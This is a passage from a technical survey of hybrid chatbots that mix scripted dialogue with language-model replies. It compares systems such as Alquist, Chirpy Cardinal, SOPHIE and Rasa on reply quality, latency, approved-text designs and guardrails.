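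Alquist uses a selector to find the next scripted line. Designers tag each short scripted dialogue with its topics and the facts about the user that it draws on. The selector discards dialogues that can't start yet, such as one about a favourite scene when nobody has named a film, and then gives priority to those that share the most tags with the dialogue that has just finished. The user therefore returns to a related part of the script, but not necessarily to the question they left.

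The team tested 15 versions of the generator, combining three model sizes with five sets of training data. People judged each version's replies to 100 unexpected inputs, with a few preceding turns as context. The best version was the largest model, trained on empathetic conversations.

| Judgement of the best model's replies | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | 77% |
| Unrelated to the conversation | 11% |
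| Repeated something already said | 10% |
| Untrue | 2% |

In one of the paper's examples of a repetitive reply, the system asks a user whether they have ever been to Canada, just after the user has said they have never been abroad. Repetitive and irrelevant replies were far more common than false ones, but this depended on the training data. The same model trained on conversations about trivia gave untrue replies 21% of the time. It had learned to state surprising facts without learning enough true ones.

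The test used 100 replies, so the real share of acceptable ones could plausibly be between about 68% and 84%. It also covered only questions, so it didn't measure the quality of the model's statements, which are what lead back into the script. The version with the best replies was also one of the least reliable at producing the requested form, doing so only 84.5% of the time. Another version did so 98.4% of the time, and 71% of its replies were acceptable. A designer who cares most about a smooth return to the script might reasonably have chosen that version.

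Speed limited the choice further. Konrád and colleagues allowed the generator 400 milliseconds, because users would notice a longer wait once the other components added their delays. The largest model generated five replies in 347 milliseconds on a graphics processor, but took almost 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. When the rest of the system grew slower during the competition, the team cut the number of replies from five to three.

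### What Chirpy Cardinal and Alquist 5.0 changed

The 2020 version of Chirpy Cardinal generates a reply to an unexpected input only when none of its scripted modules has a response. It filters out generated replies that ask questions or give advice, and another module immediately adds a line that moves the conversation on. Alquist 4.0 could let a user talk about their drawings for another turn, but Chirpy acknowledges what the user said and changes the subject.

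Chirpy also has a module for free conversation about everyday life, which opens with a handwritten question and uses the language model to write the replies after that. In 2020, the model wrote 20 possible replies per turn, and the program usually chose one with a question. If fewer than a third contained questions, which the team took as a sign that the model had little left to ask, the program chose a statement and ended the discussion. Discussions lasted 2.75 bot utterances on average.

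Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) describe the next version in a paper also called *Neural Generation Meets Real People*. The system competed in the same round of the contest as Alquist 4.0. Its new generator was a smaller, faster copy of BlenderBot, a conversational model with three billion parameters. The generator's replies were fluent at first but soon got worse, and after seven turns they began to include lines like "I have to go", apparently because the conversations in its training data were short. The team ended free conversation after five turns and allowed the model only one question in those turns, because its later questions were often off topic.

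For sensitive subjects, Chirpy's designers wrote the start of the reply and left the model to finish it. If a user describes a personal problem, the fixed part might be "That sounds frustrating. I hope that", and the model might add "she feels better soon." With this opening, the model is much less likely to respond to bad news with a joke.

Alquist 5.0 gives the model more room. An unexpected input now starts a loop in which the model writes several replies in a row, so that the user can pursue a subject the script doesn't cover. Kobza and colleagues start the same loop in three other places:

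- when the user adds a question to an expected answer, as in "Vanilla. What's yours?"
- after certain opening questions that designers wrote specifically to start a free conversation
- where the script used to respond to an opinion with an empty phrase such as "I see"

The first of these deals with the double utterances from the end of the previous section. Alquist 5.0 catches the second half by running the transcript through a program that restores punctuation and then looking for a question mark. This is crude, but it doesn't depend on the intent classifier detecting that part of the utterance is left over.

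The program ends the loop after a set number of turns, or when the user says something like "Alright" or "I don't know", or when a classifier detects that the user has lost interest, wants another topic or wants to stop. Kobza and colleagues give two reasons for the turn limit: long detours drift from the subject, and nonsense becomes more likely as generated replies accumulate. The limit mattered so much for these models because the chance of at least one unacceptable reply grows quickly with the number of replies. If each reply has a chance q of being unacceptable, independently of the others, the chance that n replies in a row are all acceptable is (1 − q)ⁿ. At Alquist 4.0's rate of 23%, five replies would all be acceptable only 27% of the time, compared with 90% at a rate of 2%.

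The team also tried to train a model to return to the script. They gave it the next line of the conversation and had it write an utterance that would lead up to that line, but it failed to write meaningful replies. Later models can do much of this from an instruction alone. In the same year, a team at Tokyo Denki University instructed GPT-4 to respond warmly to a customer's hobby and then say, "Let's get back to the main topic." Current models can also keep to a requested form and length without special markers or extra training, which makes much of the work that went into Alquist 4.0 unnecessary. The program still has to supply the open question and the script's next step.

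### Ways back

The simplest way to return to the script is to answer the user and then repeat the pending question. Chirpy Cardinal recognises 18 kinds of interruption that usually last one turn, including requests to repeat something and questions about the bot's age. If a user asks it to play a song, it explains that it can't carry out ordinary Alexa commands, then says "As I was saying" and repeats its previous line. The interruption doesn't change the dialogue state, so the script can process the user's next answer as usual.

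Repeating the question doesn't work when the question caused the interruption. If a user says "That's none of your business", Chirpy apologizes and changes the topic. It also avoids using these handlers twice in a row, since asking a third time probably won't help if the user has already interrupted twice.

A fixed number of free turns, as in Alquist 5.0, suits conversations in which nothing depends on the answer to the pending question, for example when a chatbot has asked about someone's favourite ice cream. A hotel's booking system needs the arrival date. It could allow free turns too, but it would have to return to the date afterwards, perhaps through a sub-dialogue with a fixed end point like those in DialBB.

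The third way is to let the model propose a change to the dialogue state, which rules then accept or reject. After the detour, the model might output that the customer wants to keep the garden and that her mother uses a wheelchair. The program checks that it has these fields and allows these values, then updates the state. This can recover information that a repeated question would miss, and it saves the user from answering twice. It also introduces a new kind of error, because the model may propose something the user never said. Rules that reject impossible dates will still accept a possible date that is wrong. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, the script still has to read the value back and ask for confirmation.

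### Four ways to divide the work

Four recent systems share control between rules and a model in different ways. The first is Lilobot, and the second is SOPHIE, which Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*. SOPHIE plays a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer so that doctors and nurses can practise giving bad news. The third is Sharma and colleagues' system, which asks children at a robotics camp about their designs. The fourth is the Tokyo team's travel agent from the 2023 Dialogue Robot Competition, which Shukuri, Ishigaki and colleagues (2023) present in *Meta-control of Dialogue Systems Using Large Language Models*.

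| System | When the model writes the reply | What moves the conversation forward |
|---|---|---|
| Lilobot | Always, but without example replies if no intent matches | Rules that update the child's beliefs when an intent matches |
| SOPHIE | Always, with suggested replies unless the input is out of domain | Rules that track which communication skills the clinician has shown |
| Children's reflection system | Only when an answer fails a relevance check | A "yes" from the model, or the end of three follow-up questions |
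| Tokyo travel agent | Between a scripted opening and closing | The model, which follows a list of tasks and outputs command numbers |

Lilobot's rules give the child beliefs, such as how far the trainee can be trusted, and these determine what the child wants and says next. The paper describes updates to these beliefs only for messages that match an intent. If the beliefs change in no other way, a trainee who comforts the child in unusual words gets a warm reply, but the child's recorded trust stays the same. The next scripted step may then seem too cold for the conversation. The older version of Lilobot would have fallen back on a line about the child's current goal, such as wanting the trainee to call the school, which ignored the trainee's message but was consistent with the child's recorded beliefs.

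Al Owayyed and colleagues chose not to let the model change the beliefs directly. They argue that language models aren't trained to turn conversation into exact entries in such a system, and that the model should work with the rules instead of replacing them. As a compromise, the model could propose a small rise in trust after an unmatched message, and the rules could cap it.

In SOPHIE, a classifier labels what the clinician says as empathetic, explicit or empowering, the three skills the course teaches. A scripted framework uses these labels to find the current point in the conversation and suggests replies to GPT-3.5-turbo. If the clinician says something outside the framework, the model responds directly. Haut and colleagues don't explain how the program recognises such remarks or whether they affect the framework's state. Rules end an exercise once the clinician has shown the skill several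 times or five minutes have passed without it, which limits how long an unexpected question can divert the exercise.

The children's system follows its script much more closely. People wrote the main questions, which range from the child's goals to their feelings about the final show. When a child answers in their own words, Llama 3.1 8B first decides whether the answer is relevant and detailed enough. The prompt for this check includes five to ten sample answers to that question, each with the correct verdict and a reason. If the answer passes, the script moves on; otherwise, the model writes one follow-up question before the script can continue. After three follow-ups, the script moves on anyway, so that a child with nothing more to say doesn't get stuck.

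In one conversation, a child who wanted a robot that could walk and talk said they would make it "by coding". The model used the child's earlier answer to follow up on this vague one, asking what coding skills or tools would make the robot walk and talk. Another follow-up was less successful. When a child mentioned working on the robot's hair, the model asked how the hair might be connected to building a robot that can walk and talk. The prompt contained the right history, but the model forced a connection that wasn't there.

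The relevance check also accepted answers it should have rejected. One child gave abstract answers with little connection to the questions, and the model passed every one, so the child never received a follow-up. The study had only nine children, too few to establish an error rate, but such cases show that a single yes-or-no decision has to cover quite different situations. A child who hasn't understood the question needs a follow-up, while one who writes "leaveeeeeee meeeeee alone" needs the conversation to stop. Alquist 5.0's test for lost interest would help here.

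The Tokyo system gives the model the most control. Its single 146-line prompt lists the tasks in order, from asking about hobbies to confirming the travel plan, but allows GPT-4 to reorder or skip them if the customer's needs require it. At each turn, GPT-4 outputs either a reply or a single digit that program code recognises and acts on: 0 ends the conversation, 1 finalises the plan, 2 shows pictures and 3 proposes a plan. Unexpected questions need no special handling because the model already writes every reply and can return to the list afterwards.

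The weakness is that the program carries out whatever command the model selects. Shukuri and colleagues prompt the model to finalise the plan only after the customer has settled on two sights and heard a restaurant suggestion, but they describe no separate check that this has happened. The program could easily keep its own record of the chosen sights and block command 1 until there are two. The team reports that the system worked as intended in the competition task, but gives no count of wrong or premature commands.

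### Where replies and script don't fit

Generated promises are perhaps the most serious problem, because the user may act on them. Models learn phrases such as "I'll let them know" from human conversations, and these are natural things to say in a travel agency, but nobody will receive the message unless program code sends it. One remedy, suggested by the Tokyo system's command list, is to let the model offer only actions that have a command and to have the robot confirm an action only after the code has carried it out.

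Information can also get lost when a conversation leaves the script. A script specifies where to store the answer to each of its questions, but not where to store something the user mentions unprompted. Alquist 4.0 handles this with a component called Skimmer, which searches every user utterance for patterns its designers have listed. If someone talking about films says, "I was with my brother at the cinema yesterday," Skimmer records that the user has a brother. It works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the bot's last line. Skimmer misses anything its designers didn't anticipate, and an overly broad pattern could record a brother for someone who says they never had one. Its rules can include words that must not appear in the utterance, which prevents some of these mistakes.

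A generated reply can contradict an earlier generated reply or a scripted line. BlenderBot 3, the model on which Kobza and colleagues based part of their system, told a tester that it had never been to Vienna, then said a few turns later that it had been there and enjoyed it. Their own version repeated itself less but contradicted itself about as often. Chirpy Cardinal's scripted answer to questions about the weather is that it lives in the cloud, but in one sample from its generator it says it has just come back from a run. Putting the fixed facts about the character in every prompt should help prevent contradictions with the script. To prevent contradictions with earlier generated replies, the program also has to keep a record of what the model has claimed.

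Changing the subject is difficult even for people. In *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024, and human volunteers, to chat about one subject while finding out something unrelated. In one example, the subject is fishing and the hidden question is whether the user cares about audio equipment. Each had 50 conversations, and other people judged whether any utterance felt abrupt.

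| Who led the chat | Obtained the answer | At least one abrupt utterance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 92% |
| Human | 88% | 80% |

Some abrupt utterances introduced the question with no connection, and others invented an unnatural one. Some started from a natural connection but dwelt on the question for too long. In the last type, the model kept pursuing the question after the user had answered it. Tracking whether the user has answered can prevent this. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 88% of the time about whether a conversation had revealed the answer, so Sato and colleagues had the program check after each turn and remove the question from the prompt once it had an answer. They also trained GPT-4o to detect abrupt utterances so that the model could rewrite them. Even so, only 103 of the 650 conversations they collected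 succeeded on both counts.

This task is harder than what most hybrid systems have to do, because the researchers chose questions unrelated to the subject and the model had to introduce them unobtrusively. A travel robot can return to its plan openly. Since people did no better than GPT-4o at disguising the change, a plain "Going back to your day in Kyoto" seems better than an elaborate connection. In an example conversation from the 2020 Chirpy paper, the system moves from the violin to a character in *The Matrix* by saying "I remember you mentioned Neo." The change is still abrupt, but the user can tell where the new subject came from.

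The tone can also change, because scripted lines are often short and careful, while a model's may be longer and more effusive. The robot can then seem like a different person when the customer asks a question. Lilobot and SOPHIE partly avoid this by having the model write the expected replies too, but people then no longer approve the exact wording of any reply. A system that keeps its scripted lines can instead show the model several of them as examples and limit its replies to a similar length.

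### The wait for a reply

A pause before a generated reply can reveal the switch from scripted text, even when the reply fits the conversation. Alquist 4.0's team tried to keep generation under 400 milliseconds, but later teams accepted longer waits for better replies. Chirpy's second generator took just under one second on average and up to two seconds. Alquist 5.0 averaged 1.3 seconds with its smaller model alone and 2.2 seconds with the larger model, which wrote about 92% of its replies.

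Chi and colleagues reduced the wait by starting the generator at the beginning of every turn, before the program had determined whether it would need the result. If a scripted module could respond, the program discarded the generated text. This wastes computing power, but the user doesn't have to wait for the detector to finish before the generator starts. Kobza and colleagues saved time on retrieval by stopping searches after 1.5 seconds and storing results for two weeks, which let them answer more than half of all searches immediately.

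Lilobot was much slower, taking 15 to 25 seconds per reply because of limited servers. In the experiment, the team slowed the scripted version to match, so that speed wouldn't affect the comparison, and participants complained about the delay in both. A pause this long may be believable from a distressed child typing to a helpline, but it would look like a fault in a robot at a counter. Even at a counter, speaking too early can be as bad as speaking late. Shukuri and colleagues used a second GPT-4 prompt to estimate whether the customer was about to continue, so that the robot wouldn't interrupt a customer who had only paused to think.

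### Repairing one conversation

The invented conversation about the wheelchair shows how these problems can combine and how a designer might fix them. Suppose the program sends the model only the recent turns and a role description, and the model replies, "Yes, the main path is level, and I'll ask the garden to have a ramp ready. What time will you arrive?"

The level path is still a guess, and nobody will ask for a ramp. The customer also answers the question at the end of the reply with "About ten," while the script is still waiting for a yes or no about the garden. The classifier labels her answer "other", and the program calls the model again. The robot says that ten is a lovely time to visit, then moves on to the next sight. The dialogue state doesn't include the arrival time, the wheelchair or a decision about the garden, so the robot may leave the garden out of the plan while the customer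 still expects a ramp there.

A repaired version would work as follows:

1. Before the program calls the model, a rule finds the word "wheelchair" and records a possible access need. The model, which can read the whole sentence, proposes that the customer's mother will be in the group, and the program stores this as unconfirmed.
2. The program looks up the garden in the database and finds its history and opening hours, but nothing about access. It puts this entry in the prompt, together with the recent turns, the open question and two scripted lines as examples of tone. The prompt asks for no more than two sentences, with no questions, no promises and no facts that aren't in the entry.
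3. While the model writes, the robot says a scripted "Let me see what I have on that."
4. The model writes, "I don't have any information about wheelchair access at the garden. It would be best to check with them before you go."
5. The script adds, "If your mother is coming with you, shall I keep it as a possible choice?" This is a variant of the pending question that designers wrote for detours about access. Repeating the original question word for word would have sounded as if the robot hadn't listened.

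The customer says, "Yes, if she can get in." A yes/no classifier would probably output yes and lose the condition. The model can propose two changes to the state, marking the garden as a possible choice and access as something to check. The rules accept both because the garden was the subject of the open question and both values are on the permitted list. They also mark the mother's presence as confirmed. When the robot later chooses a second stop, it can leave out sights that the database lists as having steps, and the script for the final plan can remind the customer to contact the garden.

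This takes more design work than sending the question to a model, mostly on the rules and the state. Designers can't prepare a variant for every possible detour, so they would have to start with the most common subjects in their logs. The ban on promises is only an instruction, which a model will usually follow, so the program needs another way to catch the occasional reply that offers a ramp.

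## Letting the model select or reword approved text

In the last example, the model was writing the whole reply, so it could offer a ramp that nobody would prepare. A designer can prevent such errors by giving the model less to write. In the strictest design, the model only picks an approved passage. In looser designs, it writes the words around a value that the program inserts, rewords a scripted reply, or drafts replies that people approve before deployment.

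Suppose the travel company has added three checked passages to its entry on the garden, and the customer asks, "How much is it for my mother and me? She uses a wheelchair."

| Identifier | Approved passage |
|---|---|
| g1 | Adult admission is 500 yen. |
| g2 | A visitor with a disability certificate and one companion get in free. |
| g3 | The garden closes at five o'clock. |

### Selecting a passage

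Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen ways to connect language models with rules. They call one of them "Model Selects, Rules Write". For the garden, its first half would work like this:

1. The program sends the model the customer's question and the numbered passages.
2. The model returns identifiers and nothing else, ideally g1 and g2.
3. A rule checks that each identifier is on the list and refuses any other, such as g7.
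4. The program looks up the passages, and the robot reads them out word for word.

The model can't invent a fee or promise a ramp, because no identifier stands for such a sentence, but it can still choose badly. If it returns g3, the customer hears the closing time and will probably ask again. If it returns only g1, the reply is true, but she expects to pay 1,000 yen for a visit that may be free and has no reason to suspect a problem. Handschuh and colleagues call this a fault of relevance rather than truth, though the customer could be misled either way. A designer can reduce the risk by joining g1 and g2 into one passage, so that the model can't pick the price without the exemption.

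*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on questions about British clinical guidelines. The model first chose a guideline, then returned the numbers of the relevant lines, and the program built the answer from those lines. This worked better than telling the model to copy the relevant sentences exactly, with both large and small models. At best, the selected lines contained 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers.

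Another of their prompts asked for the smallest safe set of sentences and had the model label the safety-critical ones. The resulting answers contained less irrelevant text, but they systematically left things out. A designer worried about losing the certificate rule should probably ask for too many passages rather than too few.

Selection is harder when nobody has divided the text with questions in mind. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) had models mark the parts of research papers that answered a search query. The best language model had a word-level F1 score of 48.7 out of 100, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 53.6. The benchmark has only 20 queries, and the annotators found it hard to decide which words were relevant. A travel company can make the task easier by writing each passage to answer one question.

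The design also can't combine passages, so a customer who wants the total for three adults and two children would hear the separate prices and have to add them up.

### Selecting an action

The model can also choose what the program does next. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes how Rasa, a chatbot software company, builds systems this way. Developers write a flow for each task, a list of steps with scripted questions. In the flow for a bank transfer, the system asks for the recipient and the amount, then starts the transfer.

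The model reads the conversation and the descriptions of the flows, and turns the user's latest utterance into a few commands. A command can start or cancel a flow, store a value, ask which of several flows the user meant, request an answer from stored documents, trigger small talk or hand the user to a person. Program code checks the commands and runs the flow. If a user in the middle of a transfer says, "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?", the model outputs one command that changes the amount and another that starts the balance flow.

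The Tokyo travel agent's model also issued commands, but its program carried them out without a separate check. In Rasa's design, a command can start a transfer flow but can't remove steps from it, so a user can't persuade the model to skip the confirmation. The model can still misread the user. If it stores 450 instead of 45, the script will ask whether the user wants to transfer $450, and the user has to catch the mistake.

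Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with commands and once with Rasa's older intent classifier. The command version passed 68 of 71 test conversations, and the classifier version passed 34. The team used these tests as a guide while building both versions, and the tests varied what users did more than how they phrased it. The results therefore support the claim that commands make corrections and digressions easier to program more than they support the claim that the model understands real customers.

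For the garden question, the model would start an admission flow and record that there are two visitors and a wheelchair. Following the flow, the robot would ask whether the mother has a disability certificate, then speak the line that applies. The exemption no longer depends on the model's recall, but someone has to write the flow in advance.

### Writing words around a value

In the second half of "Model Selects, Rules Write", the model writes a sentence without access to the number that belongs in it. The program gives the model only the topic, adult admission to the garden. The model returns the words before and after a gap, perhaps "Admission is" and "for each adult", and the program inserts "500 yen". The program rejects the model's words if they contain a digit, so an invented figure can't appear beside the right one.

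Hiding the price from the model prevents it from altering the figure, which models sometimes do even when the prompt contains the right one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dosage and it sometimes "corrected" the figure to another value.

The model can still make a price wrong through the words it puts around it. "Admission is 500 yen for the two of you" halves the cost, even though the model wrote no digits. The digit test would also pass "a hundred yen off for wheelchair users", because the number is spelled out. One precaution is to have the program insert the unit along with the figure, as in "500 yen per adult", so that the model can't change either.

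*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes a related method that handles several values at once. The model receives a table of data and writes field names where the values should go. In a report on a basketball game, it might write "visitor.city", which a parser replaces with "Portland". The model can't misspell or miscopy the city, but it can name the wrong field, which puts a correct value in the wrong place.

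Handschuh and colleagues have checked their example program only against recorded model answers and have not measured the pattern itself. But they report results from an October 2026 hackathon, where one team built a generator for civil-protection alerts. The team's code built the slots and locked the official term for the hazard, and a language model filled the slots. With an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Apertus, the official term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated the alerts freely. A 70-billion-parameter version reached 98% with slots and 71% without them, so the small model with slots preserved the facts better than the large one without them.

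This was a weaker form of the pattern, because the model still saw the facts and code checked them afterwards. The figures also measure only whether the alerts kept the term and the facts, so an alert with a confusing instruction could still score well.

Many systems go further and let the model write the sentence that states the fact. *A Modular LLM-based Dialog System for Accessible Exploration of Finite State Automata* (Porta, Balestrucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, intended for blind students, that answers questions about diagrams of states joined by arrows. If a student asks whether there is a state called s9, a classifier identifies the question, a rule searches the stored diagram and returns "false", and a language model turns this into a sentence. The model is prompted to use only the retrieved data and to be brief.

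Twelve people checked 75 answers from five models for statements that were incorrect, impossible to verify, misleading or otherwise faulty.

| Model that phrased the answer | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% |

The test was small, and newer models would probably do better. Still, the gap between models is large for a task where the rules have already determined the answer. A company that runs a small model on its own computers, for privacy or to save money, has more reason to insert values with code.

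### Rewording a scripted reply

Rasa also offers a component that rewords scripted replies. It gives a model the scripted reply, the conversation so far and instructions about tone, then sends the user the model's version. In an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a bank customer wants to add a partner to a credit card. The model changes the scripted reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", to "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card", which shows that the system understood the request.

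For the garden, the scripted reply might be "Adults pay 500 yen. A visitor with a disability certificate and one companion get in free." The model could turn this into "Good news, you and your mother can both get in free!" This is friendlier and answers the question directly, but it leaves out the certificate requirement. Rewording doesn't make any error impossible, but it makes some less likely, because the rules have already chosen the reply and the model has a complete answer to work from.

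Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded reply may not keep its exact meaning, and let developers decide whether that is acceptable. *Assistant Tone*, the current guide from their company, Rasa, explains how developers can make that decision for each reply. They can exempt a reply from rewording, or write several fixed versions and have the program choose among them, for example with a warmer greeting for returning customers. Rasa also recommends tests that score whether reworded replies stay faithful to the original. These run on sample conversations during development, so they can't catch a bad rewording that first occurs with a real customer.

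### Counselling from an expert script

Counselling is a demanding test of rewording because a counsellor has to cover certain questions and respond to what the person has just said. For *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2024), fifteen people trained in health psychology wrote more than 1,800 utterances to encourage physical activity. The script follows cognitive behavioural therapy and motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change.

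The team compared four chatbots by having each of 43 participants use all four. In the most successful version, the program gave GPT-4o the conversation and the replies that the script allowed next, and the model used these to word its reply.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions it asked | Users' rating of how well it followed motivational interviewing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Script and rules only | 98.8% | 3.13 |
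| GPT-4o with a topic but no script | 12.6% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o after further training on the script | 70.2% | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o with the script in its prompts | 96.4% | 3.74 |

The 12.6% shows that a designer who needs certain questions asked has to supply them. GPT-4o had never received the questions, so the figure doesn't mean that it counselled badly. Supplying the questions in the prompt worked better than training, and the model could still answer a participant's own question before returning to the script.

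Sun and colleagues then built a version of the chatbot that used less scripted text. One call to a model decides whether the chatbot should ask a question, give advice or reflect back what the person has said. For a question or advice, a second call rewords a line that an expert wrote. For a reflection, the model writes freely, because a clumsy reflection is less dangerous than bad advice. This version needed 704 expert utterances, 37.5% of the 1,876 in the earlier version.

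In a ten-day trial with 21 people, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions with the full and partial scripts. But only about ten people used each version, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The first step is also unreliable. GPT-4 predicted the human counsellor's move correctly 50% of the time on one collection of conversations. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because several moves may suit the same moment. That argument is reasonable when the choice is between a question and a reflection, but less so when the model gives advice to someone who isn't ready for it.

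*DeepSAGE* (2026) leaves still more of the wording to the model. It divides a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy into eleven stages. A separately trained component picks the therapeutic intention for each turn, and a language model writes the utterance. In testing, a language model simulated the clients and experts judged whether the conversations were realistic, so it is not yet clear how real clients would respond.

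*Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) proposes a health chatbot that chooses between scripted and generated replies. Experts write utterances for each stage of the conversation. At each turn, a search finds the best expert utterances for the current stage, and three language models write alternatives. A filter removes generated replies that seem harmful, then a ranking model selects one reply from the expert utterances and the remaining generated ones. Expert utterances get priority at the end of a stage to ensure a smooth transition.

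Rewording approved text keeps the chatbot from repeating itself, and the group thought repetition was why people abandon scripted health chatbots after one session. But it gives up the main benefit of selection, because a user may hear a sentence that no person has approved. A ranking model that favours fluent replies could also rank that sentence above the expert's.

The group later released the design as a framework called HyLECA. *Findings from the Employing Large Language Models in Hybrid Task-oriented Chatbots* (Basar, Balaji and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers used it in experiments on quitting smoking and on sexual health, relying mainly on its scripted features. The team tested the language models afterwards by having them write alternatives to replies in the recorded conversations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how people would respond to scripted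 and generated replies together.

### Drafting replies before deployment

In the fourth design, the model may write whole replies, but it does so before any customer arrives. The process could work as follows:

1. The team collects common questions from its logs, such as what a wheelchair user and a companion pay.
2. The model drafts a reply to each one from the company's database.
3. A person checks the draft against the database and corrects it.
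4. The program stores the approved reply with an intent, and from then on treats it like any other scripted reply.

If the draft says that the customer and her mother can get in free but leaves out the words about the certificate, the reviewer can restore them. The customer then gets a complete answer without waiting for a model to write it. She sees only sentences that a person has approved, but the reviewer may overlook a mistake, especially after reading almost two hundred fluent drafts that day, and everyone who asks the question would then receive it. The system can also match her question to the wrong reply, and it has no reply to a question that nobody foresaw.

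A model can also draft the structure of a conversation. In *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs*, Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025) have a model write plans that a rule-based program later carries out. For example, the plan for telling someone a lecture's room is to find out the course and the day, then consult the timetable. The developer gives the model the required format and some sample dialogues, and can have it revise the plans after user tests.

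The model writes only the default plan and doesn't have to foresee every path through the conversation, because general rules track which questions are still open and which facts the user has supplied. Maraev and colleagues see this approach as safer than checking a model's replies during the conversation, because such checks can fail. They haven't yet evaluated their system empirically, so it's unclear how much correction the plans need. Two of them also work for Talkamatic, which sells software based on the same idea.

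### When approved text is worth the cost

The main objection to all these designs is that somebody has to write or check the text. Sun and colleagues' script took fifteen people and covered 26 topics in one field. *ADL* (2025), which introduces another language for building chatbots, points out that Rasa's developers have to define every flow, reply and conversation state. Sun and colleagues' shorter script suggests that a team can cut this work, but they counted utterances rather than hours. Reviewing a model's wording may also use up some of the time saved.

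Whether the effort pays depends on how often the system uses a reply and how much harm a wrong one does. Let C be the cost of writing, checking and updating an approved reply, and n the number of times the system uses it. As in the threshold rule, q and b are the chance and the cost of an unacceptable generated reply. If the approved reply is always right, it is worth having when

C < nqb.

Suppose an approved reply costs €20 to produce and 1% of generated replies to the same question are wrong. If a wrong reply costs €2, the approved one pays for itself after 1,000 uses. If a wrong reply costs €200, it pays for itself after ten. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, these figures rise to 10,000 and 100. As models improve, the case for approved text therefore weakens much sooner for small talk and restaurant tips, where errors cost little, than for drug doses.

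In healthcare, b can be very high. In *Deterministic Quoting*, mattyyeung argues that even a low rate of invented statements rules out most uses there, because staff can't verify every answer. mattyyeung proposes showing exact passages from the source between the model's comments. The comments may still misdescribe a passage, but a reader can compare the two, which would be harder for someone listening to a robot.

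The formula assumes that approved replies are correct, but they can become outdated. If the garden raises its price to 600 yen, a scripted reply that contains "500 yen" is wrong for every customer until someone edits it. A generated reply based on the current database would usually be right. Approved text can avoid this problem if code inserts the price from the database, and the sentence around the price can then stay the same for years. For rules that change less often, such as the exemption, the program can record which database entry each reply depends on and alert a reviewer when that entry changes.

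Designers can also combine methods in one reply, much as Sun and colleagues let the model write reflections but not advice. In the garden example, the model could briefly acknowledge that the customer is planning the day around her mother. The program would then insert the current price into a scripted sentence, and the robot would read out the certificate rule exactly as the company approved it.

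## Checking generated replies and reserving topics for scripts

Most hybrid systems still let the model write some sentences freely, and instructions in the prompt don't prevent every bad one. Designers therefore surround the model with further controls, which developers often call guardrails. A system with a full set would handle a turn as follows:

1. The program screens the user's message for danger, abuse and subjects that the company has reserved for scripts.
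2. If the message concerns a reserved topic, a script supplies the reply.
3. Otherwise the model writes a draft, which the user can't see yet.
4. One or more output checks examine the draft.
5. If the draft fails, the program tells the model what was wrong and requests another, up to a fixed number of times.
6. If no draft passes, the user gets a scripted refusal or a transfer to a person.

### Screening the user's message

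The screen should run before the intent detector. Suppose the travel robot asks whether the customer would like to visit the garden, and she answers, "Yes, but my mother's chest hurts." The detector could classify this as a yes, whereas a screen for medical emergencies would interrupt the plan and call a member of staff.

Screens use the same methods as intent detectors, from lists of emergency phrases to language models, and they make the same two kinds of error. Designers can accept many more false alarms from a screen than from an intent detector, because missing an emergency is much worse than asking an unnecessary question. The screen also needs the recent conversation, because "I don't want to be here any more" could refer to a crowded shop or to being alive.

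### Topics that designers reserve

Developers often reserve suicide risk, medical emergencies, legal commitments and prices for scripts. An unacceptable generated reply on any of these topics can do serious harm, so a script can be worth writing even if the system rarely uses it.

For suicide risk, clinicians can review a script's wording in advance, and the company can confirm that the phone number it gives works in the user's country. For legal commitments, the problem is authority, because a model can easily write "We'll refund you in full" but only the company can decide to pay. Prices are already in a database, so having a model write them only adds a chance of error.

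In a medical emergency, certain questions must be asked in a certain order. Handschuh and colleagues tested dialogue systems on synthetic intake protocols of 4 to 96 questions. When the system used rules to choose each question and a model only to phrase it and judge the answer, it reached the right decision in all 770 runs. When the model had to apply the same rules itself, it was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors, 45 were unsafe.

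Their telephone-triage test is less favourable to rules. It suggests that rules can make a system's errors easier to trace without making it more accurate. With 14 simulated callers, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in only 243. All of the hybrid's errors had one cause, in the component that judged callers' answers. The researchers found it by reading the recorded verdicts and corrected it in one place. The hybrid was then right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers, about level with the model alone.

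### Programmable rails

Developers can build these controls themselves or use a toolkit. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) introduced an open-source toolkit from Nvidia that runs between the application and the model. Developers write its rules, called programmable rails, in a language called Colang. *ML-On-Rails* (2024) divides the rails into topical rails, which guide what the conversation covers, and execution rails, which include fact-checking and moderation.

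Suppose a shop wants a script to handle every refund request. In the 2023 design, a topical rail would work roughly like this:

1. The toolkit computes an embedding of the user's message and finds the most similar example messages. Each example has a short standard label, such as "ask for refund".
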